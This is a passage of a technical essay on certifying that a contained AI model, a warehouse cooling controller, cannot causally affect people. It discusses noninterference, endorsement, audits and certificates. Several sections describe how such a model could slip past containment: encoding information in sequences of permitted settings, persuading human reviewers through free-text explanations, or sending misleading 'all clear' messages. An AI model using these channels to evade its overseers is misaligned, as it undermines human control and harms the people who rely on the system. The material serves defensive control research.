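The auction is malleable because an attacker who had to supply their own number could not always bid exactly one more than Alice. If the auctioneer ignored the bids and always announced zero, Bob's formula would make no difference and the program would pass. That program would still fail the 2017 definition, which depends on the endorsement written in the code as well as its effect.

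### What LLMbda's theorem protects

Endorsement in LLMbda relaxes the integrity part of a label (who could have influenced a value) but does not change the confidentiality part (who may read it). If the model reads the confidential delivery schedule and chooses setting 4, the 4 starts out untrusted and confidential to the company. After endorsement it is trusted but still confidential, so the controller is allowed to act on it and the contractor's program is not allowed to read it.

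Garby and colleagues prove that this separation holds. Their noninterference guarantee protects secrets from an observer who can see all data with a low enough confidentiality level, regardless of the data's integrity. The secrets stay protected no matter what untrusted inputs an attacker supplies or how the program endorses them.

The theorem protects the delivery schedule but not the technician. "No causal path" is a claim about integrity, which endorsement relaxes and for which Garby and colleagues offer no guarantee. Once the gateway has endorsed the setting as trusted, a tracker would no longer attribute the alert to the model.

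However, the theorem covers any division of labels into two independent parts, and an operator could choose a more useful division. One part could record whether a value may drive machinery, and the other whether it may affect what a person sees. The gateway would endorse the setting for machinery only. The log would keep the mark that bars the setting from affecting what people see, so the tracker would block any alert computed from the log. The maintenance program would have to run inside the tracked system, and the operator would have to schedule compressor inspections by date.

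A certificate based on this theorem should state how the operator divided the labels. Garby and colleagues note that if endorsement is allowed to change the whole label, the theorem still holds but guarantees nothing.

Exceptions accounted for a fairly small part of the agent's usefulness. On the banking tasks, removing endorsement reduced successful runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with the language model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The tasks came from a benchmark, so the proportion could be very different on other tasks.

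### Restricting the model to five settings

An exception is easier to check when it allows only a few values. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an agent answering an untrusted email asks an isolated language model to sort the email into one of a few categories, then endorses the category as the subject line of its reply. A malicious email can affect the subject line only by changing which category appears. With n categories, the email controls at most log₂ n bits.

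The same reasoning supports the optional exception in FIDES for data that can take only a few values. Costa and colleagues also let the FIDES planner inspect hidden data using constrained decoding, which forces a language model's answer into a specified form. In LLMbda, a program that marks an endorsement must also check the answer against a list of allowed values, because the endorsement alone doesn't limit the answer's size and could let through an entire essay.

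For the cooling model, five settings give

log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per decision.

This limit holds however capable the model is, because it depends on what the gateway can pass on. Silence would be a sixth option and would raise the limit to 2.58 bits, unless the gateway repeats the previous setting when the model sends nothing.

The limit applies to one decision, but the model makes one every hour.

| Period | Decisions | Possible sequences | Most the settings can convey |
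|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| One day | 24 | About 6 × 10¹⁶ | 56 bits |
| One year | 8,760 | 5⁸⁷⁶⁰ | About 20,300 bits |

A year of settings could therefore encode about 420 words of uncompressed English. Sabelfeld and Sands make the same point about a function that reports only whether a guess matches a secret. Enough guesses can reveal the whole secret.

Repeated decisions can also do physical damage that no single decision could. Setting 1 may be harmless for an hour but could thaw the stock over two days. Switching between 1 and 5 every hour could wear out the compressors. If the maintenance program counts 5 as "high", the model can still call out the technician by choosing 5 twice.

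The operator therefore needs a rule about sequences, like the one the containment layer applied when it dropped the second "high". There are too many daily sequences (6 × 10¹⁶) to check one by one, but the algorithm for finite machines compares pairs of states instead of whole histories, so it could determine whether any permitted sequence would change the technician's screen.

### Can a person review the output?

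Many operators would want someone to approve each setting before the controller applies it. This might well make the warehouse safer, but the reviewer is a person, and the model affects what they see every hour. The literal claim that the model has no causal path to people is then false, even if the reviewer rejects everything. At most, the operator could claim that the model affects other people only through the reviewer, which allows any effect the reviewer approves.

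A reviewer who sees only the number 4 has little basis for rejecting it. A 200-word explanation from the model would help, but it could also convey nearly 10,000 bits and persuade the reviewer to approve a bad setting. Having an ordinary program show the reviewer the current temperature and the age of each compressor would be safer. The model's earlier settings would still have affected the temperature, but the reviewer would not be reading text written by the model.

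People can review the exception without being affected by the model's actions if they do so before the operator installs it. When the engineers decide that settings 1 to 5 are acceptable, the model hasn't yet sent any commands for them to respond to. They can take months over the decision. But if they revise the list a year later after reading the logs, the model's past settings will have influenced them.

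### Form and content

Rules about the form of an output protect much less when the output is text. Suppose the operator lets the model send the manager a weekly note, and the gateway checks that the note is under 200 characters, contains no links and mentions only compressors that exist. "Compressor 2 is fine, so cancel Thursday's inspection" would pass all three checks. The statement about compressor 2 might be false, and even if it is true, cancelling the inspection could leave a fault in compressor 3 undiscovered.

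Moon and Varshney acknowledge that containment verification can't establish that an output is truthful, or that it doesn't deceive or manipulate its reader, because that depends on what the output means. They recommend combining it with methods that act on the model itself. They also hope for a theorem that would combine their guarantee with statistical limits on how often a model's output breaks a rule about content. Such limits hold only for a specified range of inputs, so the combined guarantee would no longer cover everything the model might do.

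A fixed list of messages solves part of the problem, because people can read every message in advance and remove the manipulative ones. But the model still chooses when to send each message, so it could dangerously mislead people by sending "all clear" when a compressor is about to fail.

An operator making a claim about effects on people would also have to restrict who can receive messages. In the email example from Garby and colleagues, the policy requires a trusted subject and body, but the agent takes the recipient's address from the untrusted email. This is reasonable for a reply, and the label correctly marks the address as untrusted, but it lets an attacker decide who receives the message.

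### Is it enough to audit the exceptions?

Supporters of exceptions can reply that a short, published list gives outsiders something definite to examine. Moon and Varshney see it as an advantage that people can inspect and dispute the choice of permitted actions, which is much harder to do with a model's training.

Programmers who use information-flow tools have long assumed that they can focus their search for security flaws on the marked exceptions. Kanniwadi and Myers proved that this is justified for programs in a small language that pass a check of their labels before they run. Any attack on such a program has the same result as one by an attacker who can act only at the exceptions, by supplying values for endorsement and reading declassified results. If the program has no exceptions, this attacker can do nothing, so the program satisfies noninterference.

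The proof constructs the weaker attacker from the real one. The weaker attacker keeps a copy of the attack and of the program still to run, and uses them to work out what the real attacker would have seen. This works because, between declassifications, everything visible depends only on information the weaker attacker already has. It needs to look at the real program only when a declassification reveals something new. The full proof is about 5,000 lines in Rocq, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check.

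This is a good answer for a small gateway, because an auditor who has read its one endorsement and confirmed that the gateway passed the checker knows every way the model's commands can affect the gateway's trusted outputs. But the theorem ignores differences in whether a program finishes. Kanniwadi and Myers acknowledge that this makes the theorem unsuitable for combining separately checked programs. One program may count as equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being equivalent to the third. The usual remedy is to assume that every program finishes, but an operator would have to prove that.

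More proof could answer the question for the five settings. The operator would have to show that the gateway always responds, then check every permitted sequence against a description of the warehouse that includes everything its staff can observe. That check would fail if the description included the temperature, because the staff can feel the cold. The operator could then list the temperature as an exception and try to prove that there are no others.

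Nobody has a comparable check for free text. The operator could have an ordinary program write some of the weekly notes, chosen at random, and compare what the manager does after each kind. A clear difference would show that the model's notes influence the manager. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the model's future notes won't influence the manager, and even weaker evidence that a more persuasive model's notes won't.

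## What can an outside certifier check and sign?

An operator who tests whether the model's notes influence the company's own manager has an interest in finding no influence, so customers and regulators may want an independent check. An outside certifier usually starts with less information than the operator. They may lack the source code, the wiring plans or permission to switch anything off, and each gap limits what they can honestly sign.

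### Why one run can't show noninterference

Certifiers often begin with records of what a system did, and these records are enough to check some claims. One example is the rule that the gateway never sends a second high setting until somebody has cleared the log. An auditor can check whether a run broke this rule by reading its record from start to finish. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. Formally, a trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

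Noninterference is different. Suppose the technician's screen showed "all clear" all year. A maintenance program that ignores the log would produce that record, but so would one that was a single high setting away from sending an alert. To tell them apart, the auditor has to know what the screen would have shown in some other run. Clarkson and Schneider therefore classify noninterference as a hyperproperty, a condition on the whole set of runs. If T is the set of all runs a deterministic system can produce, the 1982 definition becomes:

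for every run t in T, there is a run t′ in T with no commands from the model and the same events for the technician.

If the certifier can reset the system, two runs are enough to refute this. In the original warehouse, a run with two high settings and a run with none end in different screens. *Testing noninterference, quickly* describes a quick way to look for such pairs. A tool called QuickCheck generates random tests while engineers are still designing a system, so that they don't waste time trying to prove something false. This would work well here because ten commands chosen by coin flips include at least two "high" settings about 99% of the time, so the first pair of runs would almost certainly expose the alert.

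Matching pairs prove much less. Suppose the maintenance program sent an alert only after one particular sequence of 24 hourly settings. There are about 16.8 million such sequences, so a certifier who tried one a day would need about 46,000 years to try them all.

Testing can cover everything only if the certifier knows a limit on the number of states. If any history exposes a difference in a machine with n states, then some history of fewer than n² actions does too, because there are at most n² pairs of states. For the three-state warehouse, the certifier could try every history of up to eight actions, fewer than 10,000 in all. For a machine with 100 states, the histories could run to 9,999 actions, and nobody could try them all. The certifier also has to get the limit on the number of states from someone who has seen inside the machine.

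### Experiments on a working warehouse

A working warehouse can't be reset, because the compressors wear, the weather changes and the technician remembers last week. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) study an analyst with the same problem, who can choose some of a system's inputs and watch some of its outputs but can't see the program or restart it. They prove that such an analyst can never be certain whether the inputs affect the outputs. Outputs that seem to follow the inputs could be a coincidence, and a system that seems to ignore its inputs may still respond to one the analyst never tried.

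However, a certifier can collect statistical evidence. Tschantz and colleagues prove that one party interferes with another exactly when changing the first party's inputs, with all other inputs fixed, changes the probabilities of what the second party sees. This is also a standard definition of a causal effect, so the certifier can test for interference using the methods of a drug trial.

Suppose the certifier may choose the cooling settings for ten weeks. They pick five weeks at random, send many high settings in those weeks, and send only "normal" in the others. They then count the technician's call-outs in each week. They pick the weeks at random because if all the high settings fell in July, they couldn't tell whether the settings or the weather had caused any extra call-outs.

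If the settings have no influence, the counts would have been the same whichever weeks the certifier had picked. There are 252 ways to pick five weeks from ten, and a permutation test compares the real choice with all of them:

p = (number of choices that give a difference at least as large as the real one) / 252.

If each of the five "high" weeks had more call-outs than any other week, then of the 252 possible choices of five weeks, only the real one gives a difference that large. So p is 1/252, or about 0.4%, and the certifier can report with some confidence that the settings affect the technician. The calculation is still valid if one week affects the next, for example through a worn compressor.

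Tschantz and colleagues ran experiments like this on Google's advertising. In each of 20 trials, they started ten web browsers, sent five chosen at random to websites about cars, and left the others idle. All ten then collected advertisements from the same newspaper site. The number of advertisements containing words such as "bmw" or "vehicle" differed between the two groups with p below 5% in 18 of the 20 trials.

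A null result can mean little. When the researchers analyzed the same data with a cruder measure, which recorded only whether a browser had received any such advertisement, they found no significant difference in any of the 20 trials. A short test can also miss a slow effect. In another experiment, Google took about 30 hours to infer a gender from a browser's visits, so a test that ended after a day would have missed the inference.

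Rare effects are even harder to detect. If the settings cause one extra call-out every hundred days on average, a 300-day test has about a 5% chance of recording none. If they cause one every ten years, the chance is about 92%. So when a test finds no effect, a certifier can state which settings they tried, what they measured and for how long, and how large an effect they would probably have noticed. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that showing noninterference requires a theory of how the system works and a proof within that theory.

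Experiments are more useful for finding readers the operator doesn't know about. Tschantz and colleagues describe how mapmakers add a nonexistent street to catch rivals who copy the map. A certifier could similarly write a made-up fault code into the cooling log. If the contractor calls to ask what it means, somebody is reading the log. If nobody calls, the certifier has learned very little, because a reader may have ignored the code.

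### What earlier certificates covered

Since the 1980s, governments have certified computers that keep programs apart. The Orange Book's highest class, A1, required no more security features than the class below it, but it did require more evidence. Developers had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the design, and verify that the design followed the policy. They also had to show that the code followed the design, but an informal argument was enough.

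Even an A1 certificate depended on particular hardware. Aesec (2017), a supplier of the operating system GEMSOS, quotes the A1 evaluation, in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) found that "the software and the hardware together" provided the system's security. GEMSOS relied on Intel processors that divide memory into segments and assign each program one of four privilege levels. A customer who moved the software to a chip without those features couldn't have relied on the evaluation.

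Later evaluations used the Common Criteria, an international standard that grades assurance from EAL1 to EAL7. One of the most demanding tested Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel (a small operating system that divides a computer into partitions). The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US government programme, oversaw the evaluation. The table draws on NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011).

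| Subject | What the evaluators covered | What they left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One processor model on one circuit board | Deciding whether to trust other devices connected to the board |
| Level 2 cache | Nothing, because it was switched off | Working out the effects of switching it on |
| Device drivers | None that run with the kernel's privileges | Supplying drivers and judging whether to trust them |
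| Configuration | The tools and instructions | Finding a trained, trustworthy person to do it |
| Covert channels | Mechanisms that eliminate most and slow the rest | Calculating capacities, and running only programs trusted not to exploit what remains |

The developer's tests exercised every instruction and every branch of the code. The evaluators ran all of these tests, and an NSA team then tried to break in. Few commercial products have faced so much scrutiny. Yet the evaluation would be a poor basis for isolating an AI model, because it assumes that every program on the machine is trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that it will use covert channels. An operator isolates a model because nobody can vouch for it. The seL4 proof suits this purpose better because it assumes that every program is malicious.

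A customer who wanted a numerical limit on the remaining channels also needed the developer's own analysis, which Green Hills didn't normally give out. The headline grade was misleading too. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) lists the product as "EAL 6+", but according to the validation report, the product doesn't technically satisfy any EAL because the evaluators used a special set of requirements.

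Those requirements came from a protection profile, a standard list of requirements for one type of product. According to *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03*, this profile applied only to the part of an operating system that separates programs. The sec-certs database record *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* dates the profile's certification to June 2007 and its archiving to September 2011, seven months after NIAP issued the INTEGRITY-178B certificate.

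In *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*, the NSA attributes the withdrawal to problems with cost, complexity, scale and keeping evaluations up to date on complex commodity computers. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a competing German supplier, gave a different account in Avionics International's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020). He said that NIAP considered any such profile inadequate at EAL5 and above, and pointed to the environment in which each system runs. SYSGO had a commercial reason to play down the profile, but both accounts suggest that a general-purpose certificate didn't fit the variety of real installations. An AI operator would have a better chance of certifying a small gateway that rarely changes than the server that runs the model.

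### The access a certifier needs

To check a gateway, a certifier needs its code, its configuration and the proof files, so they can run the proof checker themselves. They also need to enter the building and trace the cables. They don't need the model's weights, because the proof covers every command any model could send, so an operator can get a certificate without revealing the model.

The rest of the chain is harder to inspect because each company can generally see only the components it runs. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), argue that auditors mostly examine a model alone or a finished application from outside, and overlook how the components in between affect one another. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines, an outside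 service classifies the case as a crisis, and someone files a formal report about a moment of stress.

Neumann and Singh add that AI agents may choose their tools while they work, so the chain can differ from one request to the next. A certifier can't list such a chain's components in advance. The cooling system's components are fixed, so the certifier could ask each owner to open its part to inspection.

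Outside evaluators are getting more access inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't block their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential details and ask them to delay publication. For a certificate of isolation, the parties would have to agree beforehand that nobody may redact an assumption or an exception. Even with full access to the developer, an evaluator wouldn't see what a customer's contractor does with a log.

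A certifier also needs to know what happens after an inspection ends. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a method for rival governments that want to check each other's AI data centres. Network taps copy the traffic on the cables and compute a hash of each record. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The inspecting side receives only the signed hashes, and the data centre keeps the records. Later, the inspectors pick records at random, and the data centre must produce them inside a sealed computing environment that releases only findings both sides have agreed to disclose. The hashes are used to check that nobody has changed the records in the meantime.

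Cankaya relies on deterrence. A government that cheats repeatedly will probably get caught, so it has a reason not to start. "No causal path" requires a stronger guarantee. If a certifier samples 100 of the 8,760 hourly settings in a year, they have about a 64% chance of catching a gateway that breaks its rules 1% of the time, but only about a 1% chance of catching one that breaks them once. A year of cooling settings is a tiny file, so the certifier can check all of it.

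These records can establish that the gateway sent only permitted settings at permitted times, which is a trace property. They can't establish noninterference, because they cover a single run. If a proof shows that no permitted sequence affects the technician, the proof and the records together support the claim for that year. The tap has to be on the right cable, though, and it doesn't record traffic that took another route.

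### Why certificates lapse

NIAP's validation report covers only one version of the kernel on one circuit board, so a customer who installs any update is no longer covered, though sponsors can apply for extensions. According to *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, another sec-certs record, the product's first certificate ran from September 2008 to July 2012, and a 2009 update added a different board and processor.

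A certificate can also fail because the operator changes who may communicate with whom. Leslie, in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference* (2006), extended Rushby's method to systems whose policy changes while they run, and found that information can carry over from one policy to the next. Suppose that in January the contractor's program may read the cooling log but may not contact anyone. In February the operator cuts off the log and lets the program message the technician. Neither policy contains a route from the model to the technician, so a certifier could have approved each one separately. But the program still has January's log in memory and can act on it when it messages the technician in February.

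Leslie's definition permits this flow because each step complied with the policy in force at the time. A system can therefore pass Leslie's test even though the model's January settings caused a February call-out. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) calls such flows time-transitive and describes a system, Rx, that can block them, but only if the programmer asks for it. A certifier who wants to rule them out should require the operator to erase a program's memory before giving it a new route to people.

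The model's own memory raises the same problem. If the operator gives the model a link to the manager in June, the model's first message can depend on everything it has stored since January. A policy change can itself carry information. If the operator opens a remote-support line whenever the model reports a fault, the support staff learn about the fault from the line being open, even if nobody sends a message over it. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) offers stricter definitions than Leslie's and addresses what each party may know about the current policy.

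### The legal test of direct interaction

It is much easier for a lawyer to decide whether the cooling model falls under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The duty to inform covers systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", so the lawyer checks what the provider designed the system to do and who interacts with it. The provider's documents and a look at the interface will usually be enough, and the lawyer doesn't have to work out what would have happened in another run.

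As a background system, the cooling model is exempt from the duty to inform, even though its settings can get the technician out of bed. Conversely, a system that passes the causal test may still fall under the duty. Suppose a website has a chat assistant, and a gateway replaces every answer with the same fixed sentence. The model has no influence on what visitors read, so it passes the causal test for the text on the screen. But the provider built the assistant to talk to people, and may still have to tell them it is an AI system.

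This difference is sensible because the law is meant to let people know when they are talking to a machine. A notice on every product that an AI system had indirectly affected would tell them almost nothing. But an operator would be wrong to present the exemption as evidence of isolation. A finding that a system is exempt under Article 50 describes its intended use, so a certifier would still have to assess its effects from scratch.

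### A sample certificate

Suppose the operator has rebuilt the cooling system with a certificate in mind. The model's computer stands in a locked room and runs at a constant load. A one-way link brings in thermometer readings, and another carries settings out to a verified gateway. On every hour, by its own clock, the gateway sends "high" or "normal" in messages of equal length, and it repeats the last setting if the model is late. The controller's log stays on one machine, which erases it monthly. The maintenance program no longer reads the log, and the technician inspects the compressors on fixed dates. A certifier could then sign something like this:

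| Item | Entry in the certificate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Apart from the exceptions below, replacing any sequence of the model's commands with any other would not change the content or timing of any message to a listed observer | Proof files, which the certifier has rechecked |
| Boundary | The model's computer, both one-way links, the gateway, the controller and the log | Inspection of the room, equipment and cables |
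| Observers | Warehouse staff, the manager, the technician and the contractor's other employees | Staff records and a signed list from the contractor |
| Channels | Network messages, screens, alerts and log entries | Code and configuration of every connected system |
| Exceptions | Warehouse temperature, compressor noise and wear, and the electricity bill, all driven by settings that convey at most 24 bits a day | The gateway's proof and a year of tap records |
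| Assumptions | The hardware works as specified, the list of connections is complete, nobody opens the log, and heat, sound and radio waves from the model's room affect nobody | Inspection and measurements, which support these assumptions but can't prove them |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or immediately if anybody changes the gateway, the policy or a connection, or opens the log | Software hashes, access records and notices from each owner |

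The claim compares any two sequences of commands, so it doesn't cover people's reactions to the model's presence in the building. It also depends on the assumptions. The certifier can sign for the proof and the inspection, but the operator should sign for the log and the contractor for its own connections. That way, if a statement is false, readers will know who made it.

The certificate would remain valid if the operator replaced the model with a more capable one that runs on the same computer at the same load, but not if the operator changed even one line of the gateway's code.

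The exceptions are too broad for the operator to advertise "no causal path to human beings". If heavy cooling breaks a compressor and the technician has to come in at night, the certificate is still true, because compressor wear is on the list of exceptions.
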